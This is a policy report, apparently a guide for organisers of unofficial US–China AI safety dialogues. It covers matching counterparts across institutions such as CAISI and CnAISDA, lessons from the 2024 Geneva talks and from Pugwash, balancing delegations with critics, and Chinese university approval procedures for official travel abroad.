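Ministries with similar names can also do different work. The US Department of Commerce controls exports and contains the government's main centre for testing AI models. China's Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, but other bodies deal with testing and standards. A convener who paired officials from the two ministries might match a measurement scientist with a trade lawyer.

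### Comparing the institutions

The table compares five kinds of institution on each side. It draws partly on Sheehan's guide and describes typical cases, so a particular university or company may differ.

| Institution | Main work on AI | Independence from government | Usual route to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American think tanks, such as Brookings | Policy research and dialogues | High, though donors may have interests | Former officials on the staff |
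| Chinese think tanks, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Policy advice, sometimes with standards and testing | Low where a ministry owns them | Reports to the parent ministry |
| American universities | Research | High | Publications, testimony and personal contacts |
| Chinese universities, such as Tsinghua | Research and policy advice | Moderate, as their presidents are generally party officials | Professors who advise ministries and leaders |
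| American AI companies | Building and testing models | High, with some voluntary testing agreements | Executives' direct contact with senior officials |
| Chinese AI companies | Building and testing models | Moderate, as they must register and test models before release | Regulators and industry alliances |
| American evaluation body: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing frontier models | None, as it is a government agency | The Department of Commerce |
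| Chinese evaluation bodies, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Testing, usually alongside other research | Low, as most have government backing | Whichever authority funds them |
| American departments | Diplomacy, security, trade and standards | None | The White House |
| Chinese ministries and commissions | Regulation, planning and diplomacy | None | The Communist Party commissions above them |

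Think tanks are probably the easiest institutions to mismatch. An American think-tank scholar who writes about safety tests may never have run one, while a researcher at CAICT may run them regularly and also draft advice that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects to read. In that case the Chinese researcher knows more about the tests, but the American can criticise their own government more freely.

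University professors seem more closely matched, but a Chinese professor is more likely than an American one to also advise the state. If the dialogue is meant to influence both governments, the American delegation needs someone else who can reach officials.

### What went wrong in Geneva

The American and Chinese officials who met in May 2024 were poorly matched and expected different conversations. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

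Before the Geneva talks, a US official told reporters that the discussion would concern risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would be an exchange of views without particular deliverables, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. TechCentral reported that the official also ruled out technical collaboration and any negotiation over policies protecting American technology. Those policies were the subject that mattered most to Beijing.

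Four people who attended the first U.S.-China dialogue on AI recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, Washington said afterwards that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions.

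Judging by the agency names on the published delegation lists, the Chinese delegation to the U.S.-PRC talks on AI looks more technical than the American one. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists only the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce on the American side. China sent its foreign ministry and a party foreign-affairs office, but also the ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator.

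Diplomats and policy officials chaired the meeting for both sides. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino*, an English version of the Chinese account, names Yang Tao, then head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as China's chair. The American chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House.

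Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of both governments published in June 2026, contradicts Singer's account of the Americans. It finds that the talks ran through generalist diplomats and White House staff, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". Both may be partly right, since technical specialists could have attended while policy officials did most of the talking. The public lists don't name most participants, so they can't settle the question.

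There is more agreement about the two sides' expectations. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called the meeting "shambolic" in a conversation published by Brookings. He said poor diplomatic preparation had let the two sides arrive with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

Better matching might not have saved the talks. If the Chinese delegates had instructions to raise export controls, model testers sent in their place would have had the same instructions. Beijing may have chosen diplomats because of what it wanted to discuss. An unofficial convener has an advantage because it can invite people without instructions, who are more likely to talk about what they know.

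A convener can still learn from Geneva to look beyond a list of institutions and find out what each person does. It also matters which office leads. Yang's department manages relations with a region, so export controls are a natural subject for it. Sheehan would have preferred the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which now coordinates AI policy across the ministry. In an unofficial dialogue, a retired ambassador to Washington and a retired arms control negotiator may similarly have the same rank but want to discuss different subjects.

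The easiest precaution is to ask every participant, a few weeks ahead, for a short paragraph on what they hope to discuss. If half the answers are about testing and half are about chips, the convener can change the agenda or the guest list. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them. But a convener who bans the subject entirely may lose people who consider it the main AI issue between the two countries. A separate session on export controls, with participants who understand trade policy, might keep the subject from dominating the other sessions.

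### Knowledge of testing and the authority to use it

Like Xiao, the Asia Society study describes an "expertise-authority gap", but locates it within each government. The officials who know most about testing models often have no authority to make decisions, and those with that authority often don't know how to judge a test.

The study looks for five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political approval. It finds no agency in either country that combines all five.

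Most of the US government's testing expertise is in CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Five major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, voluntarily let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot license a model or block its release. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order.

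The Treasury has the authority that CAISI lacks, because the president put Bessent in charge of the talks, but it has little experience of AI policy and only a small staff to work on it. The National Security Agency has both technical skill and political influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first conversation with China. The executive order began to narrow the gap by setting up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, led by security agencies working with CAISI. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

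The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, already combines AI testing with security experience. Since April 2024 it has assessed Anthropic's models in a classified setting for risks of nuclear and radiological proliferation. A retired specialist from the agency could be very useful in an unofficial dialogue, though much of what that person knew would be secret.

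Beijing has a similar problem. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks, but it depends on outside experts and cannot direct the more powerful agencies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, coordinates AI policy across ministries but mainly works on industry and data centres. Research institutes can test models, but they can't set national-security priorities and don't seem to work as closely with developers or security agencies as CAISI does.

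Sheehan's guide suggests that the Chinese gap is narrower on compulsory testing. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces the country's binding AI rules, including compulsory tests before a model's release. It also serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff. For most of the past five years, its tests dealt mainly with politically unacceptable content. But in 2025 two bodies under it published a framework that covers extreme risks such as loss of human control, and they are now turning it into technical standards. Sheehan therefore considers the regulator the best official counterpart on compulsory testing. According to the Asia Society study, however, no Chinese agency has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. The two views are compatible if the regulator has the power to test for such risks but is only beginning to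 do so.

The regulator has little experience of dealing with foreign officials on technical questions. Sheehan finds a similar problem throughout the Chinese system, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and powerful people often lack the experience or desire to talk. He describes parts of his guide as informed speculation because outsiders can't easily see rivalries between ministries.

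An unofficial convener can avoid mismatched delegations by inviting a model tester and a former official or adviser from each country. The testers can then examine each other's methods while the other two work out who at home could act on the results. If one country sends only testers and the other only advisers, the group may repeat the conversation that failed in Geneva.

Even two testers can misunderstand each other. According to the Asia Society study, Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, an argument that people in Washington can easily take as a demand for American technology. The convener should ask both testers beforehand what they mean by an evaluation and what access they assume it requires.

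### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Many Americans looking for a Chinese counterpart will start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose founders presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. The best account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews.

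CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. It came about partly because China had no safety institute of its own. In 2024, as the United States prepared the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, foreign experts told Chinese colleagues that China would need one even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan. Several Chinese organisations wanted the role, and the government avoided choosing among them by backing a network of existing institutions.

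CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a ministry body with little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* also describes CnAISDA as effectively a consortium, unlike many of its foreign equivalents.

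The main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because foreign and domestic audiences have different priorities.

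CnAISDA's official status is unclear. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support but did not say which ministry provided it. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the NDRC. Sheehan has since heard that it comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government.

Three people at Tsinghua explain much of its influence, and each would need a different American counterpart.

Fu, the former vice foreign minister, does not appear on CnAISDA's website but championed it publicly in Paris. She is honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the institutions the foreign ministry consults. Her natural counterpart is a retired senior diplomat or defence official who has worked on technology. She also takes part in technical arguments, and in an article about the launch she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio over open models, arguing that their transparency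 makes problems easier to find.

Andrew Yao's standing comes from his work in computer science, so his closest American counterpart is an eminent scientist such as Stuart Russell. Yao has warned about the dangers of AI in China as well as abroad. In 2024 he told a large conference in Shanghai that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI.

Xue Lan is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 the expert committee he chaired published ethical norms calling for AI always to remain under human control. An American professor of public policy would match his research background but would probably lack his access to government, unless the professor had also served on a federal advisory committee.

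None of the three is known for testing models, so a convener who invited all of them would have an impressive Chinese delegation but nobody for an American tester to question.

### How far CnAISDA can stand in for CAISI

CnAISDA and CAISI are reasonable counterparts for making introductions and exchanging general information. Singer and colleagues see some value in a clear point of contact in China. Neither organisation can force a company to delay a model, so they differ less in authority than their legal status suggests.

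CAISI and CnAISDA are poorly matched for testing, because CAISI employs people who evaluate models, while CnAISDA leaves evaluation to its members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and CAICT have done substantial safety testing, including checks on whether models could help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of some of this work is unclear. An American evaluator should therefore meet a named researcher from one of these institutions. The convener can ask CnAISDA to suggest candidates, but should also look elsewhere, because its known members don't include the standards and cybersecurity bodies under China's internet regulator.

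Two of the most likely choices have complications. The Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, so a lawyer should check what American participants may share with its staff. The Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Even an excellent tester from there may have colleagues who build competing models.

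CAISI is also a difficult counterpart. Its staff are serving officials, so their presence would make a meeting Track 1.5. Because CAISI assesses Chinese models, Chinese participants might suspect its evaluators of collecting material for the next report. According to the Asia Society study, US officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts by June 2026, even at international meetings both attended. A former CAISI evaluator or a company's safety tester would usually be easier to invite.

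Official talks may eventually produce a better match. According to the Asia Society study, such talks could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members. Bessent's plan to share testing methods with China would give both governments a reason to name people responsible for testing.

### A procedure for finding counterparts

The convener should match people by function first. For each seat, it helps to write one sentence on what the person must contribute, such as "has run tests for dangerous biological knowledge" or "knows how a ministry would handle an incident report". The convener can then look for someone on each side who fits that description, whatever their job title.

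*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used this approach before CnAISDA existed. It divided the work of the American and British institutes into functions and looked for Chinese organisations that did each one. For international cooperation, it pointed to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Because the work of two standards groups did not yet overlap enough, it did not strongly recommend them. This caution is worth copying because an organisation with a suitable name may have done very little on the subject.

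For official talks, Sheehan's guide suggests pairing Americans with China's internet regulator on compulsory testing, its science ministry on where AI research is heading, and its industry ministry on practical applications. A Track II convener can seldom invite these officials, but can look for researchers who advise them or work on their standards.

The convener next checks the candidates' expertise, meaning the work they have done themselves. Two people may both direct evaluation teams, but one designs tests while the other manages budgets. The convener can ask each for a recent piece of work and show it to the proposed counterpart. If the counterpart has detailed questions about it, the match is probably good.

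Seniority is the least important criterion, but the convener shouldn't ignore it. A senior figure who sits opposite a doctoral student may feel slighted, and the student may say little. Counterparts don't have to be exact equals. Fu and John Allen, who led the first rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, came from very different careers, but each had standing at home. The convener usually needs to match only the heads of delegation closely by rank, and can fill the other seats by function and expertise.

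The convener should then show the proposed pairs to a co-convener on each side. Co-conveners can judge the access of candidates from their own country better than a foreigner can, and can say whether a candidate would regard the proposed counterpart as an equal. But they have favourites and may propose colleagues from their own institution, so the convener should also get a second opinion from someone at another institution in the same country. This is particularly useful in China, where Tsinghua is at the centre of many of these contacts.

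Some participants have no single counterpart. Zeng Yi, for example, directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models, and he also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Few Americans do both, so the convener could pair him with a safety tester and a former official. The NDRC has no American equivalent because no US agency plans the economy as it does. The convener could pair a Chinese economist who advises the NDRC with one American who knows industrial policy and another who has coordinated technology policy at the White House.

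When one participant is matched with two from the other side, the two should divide the subject beforehand and share one speaking slot, so that their counterpart isn't answering questions from both at once. The convener also has to allow for the extra seat when balancing the numbers.

Not every participant needs a counterpart. In a meeting about incident alerts, both sides need someone who can tell a malfunction from an attack and someone who knows how a warning reaches a leader. But a historian of Cold War hotlines could help both delegations even if only one side brings one.

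## Avoiding a room of people who already agree

Two delegations can be well matched in expertise and rank and still mislead each other if everyone in the room already wanted the meeting to happen. This can come about without anyone intending it. A convener starts by inviting acquaintances, who are mostly people who go to such meetings. Those who think the exercise is naive decline, citing other commitments. Participants then recommend friends for the next round, and the foreign host asks for the return of guests who were polite about its country. After a few rounds, the group may be friendly and experienced but quite unlike the people it is supposed to influence.

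Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that scientists could attend Pugwash conferences only by invitation. The leadership chose them, often because someone already involved had recommended them by word of mouth.

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation from London, once learned a little about the people this left out. In the late 1950s he sent scientists in Western countries a questionnaire about the conferences, and only about 20 per cent replied. He then asked British scientists why so few had answered. This time 90 per cent responded, perhaps because he had enclosed a stamped envelope. Of these, 48 per cent favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and 25 per cent were indifferent. Asked why they had ignored the first questionnaire, 17.5 per cent said they did not want to be involved in anything political. Rotblat was pleased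 with the result, but about half of those who replied did not support the conferences, and few of them would have sought an invitation or had a friend who thought of suggesting them.

Peace workshops attract like-minded people. Nadim Rouhana, who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians with Herbert Kelman, reviewed the field in 2000 in a companion chapter to the one by Saunders and colleagues. He observes that many participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they joined. Organisers may therefore credit a workshop for goodwill that participants brought with them.

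### Three kinds of agreement

Critics who call a dialogue one-sided seldom specify what its participants agree about. The participants may sympathise with the other state, believe in dialogue, or believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, although conveners easily treat them as a single outlook. For example, an American may distrust Beijing and fear loss of control over AI even more because of that distrust. A business consultant may like China and enjoy dialogues but regard AI catastrophe as science fiction.

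Each kind of agreement gives the other side a different false impression.

| What a delegation shares | What the other side may wrongly conclude | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy with the other state | The rival government would drop a policy such as export controls for a small concession | Someone who helped design the policy and still defends it |
| Belief in dialogue | The rival government values the channel and would keep it open in a crisis | A former official who once advised against such talks |
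| Belief in severe AI risk | The rival government would accept costly limits on AI development | A technical expert who doubts the catastrophic scenarios |

These mistakes can spread well beyond the meeting. Rouhana warns that a participant who tries out an idea may take private citizens' reactions as a sign of what those citizens' government would accept. He also lists it as a strength of such workshops that people can go home and say from direct experience that many on the other side find an idea acceptable. That claim is persuasive, but a biased guest list makes it false. If ten American participants all favoured a joint limit on training powerful models, a Chinese colleague could honestly tell a ministry that Americans would welcome one. The ministry would then have been badly prepared for the Shenzhen summit, where President Trump spoke against global regulation.

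Shared belief in severe risk is the hardest bias to notice in an AI safety dialogue because it looks like a qualification. A group discussing loss of control needs people who have studied the subject, and people tend to study dangers that worry them. This bias does little harm if the group wants to publish a warning, since signatories are supposed to agree, but it is a serious weakness if the group wants to find out what governments might do. Kimmel's small survey also suggests this problem, since the optimists in it were the people from Track II and AI safety work.

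Chinese delegations can mislead Americans in the same ways. Scholars who have built careers on contact with foreigners may make Beijing seem more willing to report AI incidents than it is. The authorities who approve their travel can also bias who attends.

### Pugwash's reputation in Washington and Beijing

Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first Pugwash conference, was one of the richest men in the United States and an outspoken friend of the Soviet Union. He had hosted the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. Newspapers often described the conferences as his own project, and he encouraged them to. In the autumn of 1960, three leading American members wrote a public letter to play down his role. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), the letter acknowledged that Eaton had funded three conferences in Canada and much of a fourth in Austria.

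Despite the letter, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Thomas Dodd published a staff study in May 1961 that portrayed the conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) returned to Soviet attempts to influence the meetings. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista writes that on the rare occasions when Pugwash attracted attention in the United States, it was typically as a target of red-baiting.

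The charge was largely unfair. Dodd's staff relied on friendly coverage in left-wing publications, but according to Kraft and Sachse, the organisers had tried to recruit Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with government connections. The accusation did little damage at first. President Kennedy appointed a Pugwash participant, Jerome Wiesner, as his science adviser, and the group's influence in Washington peaked around the partial nuclear test ban of 1963.

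The damage came under Lyndon Johnson. In September 1964 Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty, who were attending a conference in Czechoslovakia, asked the White House for the usual message of greeting. The White House refused, after a State Department official noted that criticism in Congress over a message might hurt the president in an election year. The conference's organisers then gave the critics more material by announcing that a working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, complained of a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies".

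Pugwash's reputation was only one reason it lost influence. Johnson disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists, many of whom opposed the war in Vietnam, and better relations with Moscow gave governments other ways to talk. It is hard to say how much influence Pugwash would have kept with a better reputation. But Dodd's accusation, which had seemed harmless for three years, became damaging as soon as a president had reason to fear it. A convener whose dialogue is in favour today should not assume that its reputation is safe.

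The American group broke with Eaton and stopped taking his money in the early 1960s, then struggled to replace it. In 1963 it approached about thirty foundations, mostly without success, and by 1967 a fundraiser was asking Eaton for $10,000 again.

Chinese officials also objected to the break with Eaton. They liked him, he had publicly attacked American policy towards their country, and in 1962 they cited the efforts to break with him as proof of "reactionary" American influence. China had already stopped attending after 1960, mainly because it was falling out with Moscow and thought that Soviet, American and British interests dominated the conferences. It did not return until 1985. Some people on the European left suspected that the American government was manipulating Pugwash, and the chemist Linus Pauling claimed, without evidence, that the CIA had given it $100,000.

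So a convener cannot become neutral simply by moving away from whichever side is complaining, because the other side is watching too, and it is better to avoid the problem at the start. Guest and colleagues recommend money from foundations that people do not associate with a political party or with a hard or soft line on the other country. Peter Jones, in Canadian Government Executive, adds that conveners should refuse money with conditions attached and be completely open about who is paying. Conveners of an AI dialogue would be sensible to apply the same test to a funder's views on AI. If all the money comes from donors known for warning of catastrophe, sceptics will suspect that the donors also chose the conclusions.

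### Changing minds and losing influence at home

There is little evidence that the meetings themselves change people's minds enough to make the guest list matter less. Rouhana describes a study by Bargal and Bar, who compared Arab and Jewish secondary school students who attended workshops with students who did not. The changes in attitude, measured separately for each year from 1984 to 1988, were favourable in some years and unfavourable in others. Bargal and Bar suspected that major political events had more effect than the workshops, though they also thought their questionnaires had missed some of the change.

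We can infer little about retired generals from teenagers, and this kind of comparison cannot rule out that the students who attended already differed from those who did not. Better evidence is hard to get because a proper experiment would have to assign people at random to a dialogue or a control group, and senior figures are unlikely to accept that. There seems to be no comparable study of AI dialogues.

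People who learn something in a dialogue may not retain it. Rouhana and Kelman brought together the same high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians over several years. At each meeting there were signs that participants could not always apply what they had understood earlier to new events, especially when relations had been bad between meetings. At home they had heard every incident explained from only one point of view.

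Rouhana writes that participants who hold on to a new view may be accused of siding with the enemy or betraying their community, and may lose their place in the debate. Many therefore keep quiet or soften what they learned until little of it remains. During the campaign for the 1998 Northern Ireland peace agreement, one Unionist leader told a journalist that he used the term "responsibility sharing" with supporters because they received it a little better than "power sharing". The wording may have helped win support for the agreement, but a participant who constantly has to disguise a conclusion may end up conveying a different one.

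A convener can help by giving participants specific findings to take home, such as a fault that both sides' testers found. A finding like this is easier to defend to suspicious colleagues than an impression that the other side is more reasonable than expected.

A participant's reputation among colleagues before the trip also matters. Left-wing Israelis had met representatives of the Palestine Liberation Organization for years, which made such contact somewhat more acceptable. In Rouhana's judgement, the contact gained more legitimacy when prominent mainstream Israelis took part, including members of parliament, a former ambassador and a future minister. He does not measure this effect, but it fits Kelman's preference for people near the political centre. By the same reasoning, an American who has argued for export controls for years can report that a Chinese laboratory takes safety seriously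 without immediately being called naive.

### The case for and against inviting hawks

A hawk here is someone who favours a hard line towards the other state. Hawks can tell the other delegation which proposals would fail in their own capital, and why, before anyone has spent a year on them. They can also reach people who would ignore someone known to favour cooperation. If critics later attack the dialogue, a convener can point to the hawks as evidence that it was not a gathering of sympathisers. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with varied views of the other country partly for this reason, but note that the protection is weaker when organisers keep the names secret.

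None of this requires hawks to change their minds, which is fortunate given how little evidence there is that they would.

Someone who opposes the meeting has a reason to spoil it, and can do so by leaking a careless remark or making speeches for an audience at home. The harm is greatest when participants on the other side have to justify their conduct to their own authorities afterwards. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the Soviet scientists assured the Communist Party that they had followed its line and defended government policy against American challenges. An aggressive guest forces such participants to defend their government, which takes time away from the rest of the discussion.

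The same Soviet report named Paul Doty as an American who had repeatedly provoked disputes. But a small group of Americans and Soviets stayed on for a private meeting, and the report described their discussion of relations between the two countries as candid. That meeting grew into a separate Soviet–American study group on disarmament. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had proposed it, fell ill that year and handed his correspondence with the Soviet organiser to Doty. Doty supported arms control, so he was not really a hawk, but his case shows that someone can argue hard with the other side and still be a good choice for maintaining contact.

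Doty argued against Soviet positions but wanted the meetings to continue. A convener should look for hawks with the same attitude. Severe critics of the other government can be invited unless they hold the meeting itself in contempt.

### A workable rule

The convener should invite respected critics of the other state who accept the ground rules, and leave out people who reject the exercise itself. To help tell them apart, the convener can ask each candidate to describe the other side's position in words that side would recognise, and to say what result would make the trip worthwhile. A candidate who answers "none" should not be invited, but the convener can still ask that person to criticise the draft conclusions.

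One critic in a delegation of ten may become a token whom everyone politely ignores, so two are better. The convener should tell the other delegation in advance who the critics are and why they are coming, because a surprise could look like a provocation. In 1967 Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell University, advised the Pugwash organisers to keep polemics in the full session and out of the working groups, where the most productive exchanges took place.

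The American critics, like the well-connected participants, should come from more than one party, and some should have friends in Congress. But party balance alone is not enough. Dodd, a Democrat, attacked Pugwash under two Democratic presidents. A delegation split equally between Republicans and Democrats would still be one-sided if all its members favoured closer relations with Beijing.

The convener should choose Chinese participants from a range of institutions, since party labels are no use for balancing a Chinese delegation. A group drawn entirely from Tsinghua may present one university's outlook as China's. A more informative group would include people who advise the internet regulator or the economic planners, someone from a security research institute and, if possible, someone from a company that builds models. At least one member should be a scholar who suspects that American safety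 proposals are meant to hold China back. Americans will meet that suspicion in any official negotiation, and it is better to hear it first from someone who can explain it at length.

The convener can also ask each participant to name someone they respect who disagrees with them about China, dialogue or AI risk, instead of asking them to recommend colleagues. It also helps to list everyone who declined and phone a few of them to ask why, much as Rotblat did with his second questionnaire. If several say that AI talks merely give China time to catch up, the convener knows which argument is missing. If none of them will come, one of them might still write two pages setting out the argument for the group to answer.

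## Getting Chinese participants cleared to attend

A Chinese professor who accepts an invitation usually still needs permission to attend. Staff of state universities and think tanks need foreign-affairs approval (*waishi shenpi*) to take part in most activities with foreigners. Zhang (2022), in *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges*, explains that employees apply for each activity separately, either to their institution's international office or to a government authority. Approval for one round of a dialogue therefore doesn't cover the next.

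### From the invitation letter to the trip report

Institutions write their own procedures within national rules. Staff at Peking University Health Science Center (2026) go through these steps:

1. They declare the trip and start the paperwork at least two months before it begins.
2. They obtain a signed letter from the foreign host, on headed paper, with the guest's details, exact dates, a local contact and any costs the host will pay.
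3. Their unit posts details of the trip for colleagues to see for five working days.
4. They apply online and attach a signed undertaking and a record of their pre-departure briefing.
5. Once the university has approved the trip in writing, they give photographs and fingerprints for an official passport and then apply for a visa.
6. After the trip they return the passport within 15 days and hand in a report within a month.

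Chinese participants need approval from several people. According to Tsinghua University's staff guide, *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请*, a department's foreign-affairs secretary checks the application, a senior colleague approves it, and the university's international office then reviews it twice. If a ministry or an organisation in another province is assembling the delegation, the application also goes outside the university for review. A Chinese co-host that recruits from several institutions should plan for this extra review.

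Senior people take longer to clear. Peking University's *国关学院教职工因公出访申报流程* (2019) estimates the working days needed to clear staff of its School of International Studies. The public notice takes five days, during which the school's administrative and Party heads can sign, and the international office takes another five to ten. Staff of deputy-division rank or above also need clearance from the university's organisation department, which manages senior appointments, and the most senior need it from the university's central office too. If the offices act one after another, an ordinary professor needs two or three weeks and a dean three to six, not counting the time to get a visa afterwards.

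Some universities cannot give final approval. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *因公出国（境）申请的说明与帮助* (2022), the city's foreign affairs office decides after the university has agreed. Travellers must then keep to the approved dates and route, so if a convener moves a meeting by a week, every Chinese participant may have to restart the approval process.

An invitation can also arrive too late for a university's annual travel plan. Staff at the Beijing Institute of Technology normally declare the following year's trips at the end of each year, and the university caps the total. Its *教职工因公出国（境）办理流程* (2025) requires someone with an unplanned invitation to take over a colleague's slot, and both must sign a note about the transfer. A convener who expects to hold a meeting in June should therefore tell likely guests the previous November, even if the venue is undecided.

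An invitation letter can be invalid because of where it was issued. Beihang University's *属地教职工因公临时出国(境)办事指南* (2025), from one of the university's institutes, requires the letter to come from the destination country and treats one from an organisation's office in China as invalid. Zhang adds that education ministry rules forbid Chinese institutions to accept invitations from foreign embassies in China. Since September 2026, whoever issues an invitation letter has also been liable for its authenticity, according to Asia Times (2026). Describing a policy dialogue as a computer science conference, which was already a poor idea, is therefore now risky.

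The five-day notice makes it harder to keep a dialogue confidential. Tsinghua's guide exempts matters that must legally stay secret, but a Track II meeting would not clearly qualify. The convener can promise not to publish names, but a Chinese participant's colleagues may still learn about the trip.

The report a participant writes afterwards is routine and doesn't necessarily mean they work for an intelligence service. The other delegation should still know about the report. A convener can make things easier for everyone by circulating a short summary, without names, for participants to use in their reports.

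### Official trips, private trips and passports

On an official trip, an employer sends someone abroad to work, normally on an official passport that the employer keeps between trips. A private trip is a holiday or family visit on an ordinary passport.

A trip can be official even if the guest travels on a private passport. Tsinghua staff can sometimes travel this way with the university's prior approval. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *执行因公出访活动需注意的问题* forbids staff, particularly those of division rank and above, to make official visits privately on their own passports. A convener should never suggest that a guest come "on holiday" to avoid the paperwork, because the guest would carry all the risk and many public employees need permission for holidays abroad too.

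According to Zhang, the education ministry's 2015 rules limit an official trip to five days for one country, eight for two and ten for three, with no more than six people in a group. Tsinghua applies the day limits only to administrative visits, so a professor attending an academic meeting may be able to stay longer than an administrator. The limit on group size could matter more, because a Chinese delegation of ten from a single university might break it. This is a practical reason to recruit from several universities.

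### How the rules have changed since 2001

In 2001 the education ministry let six universities, including Peking University, approve their own international conferences. It took the power back in 2007, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*.

The next tightening had more to do with money than with foreigners. In December 2012 Xi Jinping introduced the Eight-point Regulation, a set of Communist Party rules against extravagance, and the limits on travel followed over the next three years. Zhang attributes them mainly to the campaign against corruption, and notes that the ministry also banned travellers from taking their spouses.

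China then relaxed its travel controls in 2016 for academics, but not for officials or administrative staff. The British Council's *China relaxes controls on academic and research staff travelling overseas* reported that universities and research institutes could set their own plans for academic travel without government approval. Academics with permanent residence abroad no longer had to use a separate official passport.

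Around 2019 the education ministry gave leading universities some of its approval power. Zhang puts the number of universities at 75, although the ministry notice cited in the study mentions 49. They could approve visits abroad and invitations to foreign scholars, but not conferences. A dialogue might or might not count as a conference, so the convener should ask the Chinese host how the university will classify it before anyone sets a date.

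Zhang doubted that local control would make approval easier, because administrators who approve a trip can be blamed for it. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's *上海理工大学教职工因公临时出国(境)管理办法* (2025) assigns responsibility to whoever sends the traveller, approves the trip or checks the papers. Administrators have little to gain from approving a trip that could end their careers if the dialogue fails.

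By 2025 the controls had spread well beyond senior staff. *No passports, no study abroad*, a New York Times article in Deccan Herald from that August, describes schoolteachers, doctors and employees of state companies handing in their passports. Authorities had banned business trips for "ordinary research, exchange and study". The Inner Mongolia University of Technology told staff not to meet any "outside parties" abroad without authorisation. Anyone there who kept a passport for more than a week after returning risked a five-year travel ban.

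Enforcement was uneven, even between hospitals in one city. Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service, thought many of the rules came from mid-level officials trying to avoid trouble, without a clear order from Beijing. The newspaper interviewed only seven public employees, and none of those it describes was involved in AI policy. Still, a cautious administrator might easily treat an AI dialogue as an "ordinary exchange". The invitation should explain why the meeting needs this particular person, so that the administrator has a justification to show a superior.

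### Jia Qingguo's proposal

Chinese scholars have criticised the system. In 2021 Jia Qingguo, a former dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, submitted a reform proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body. He accepted that some restrictions were necessary but thought they had gone beyond a reasonable limit.

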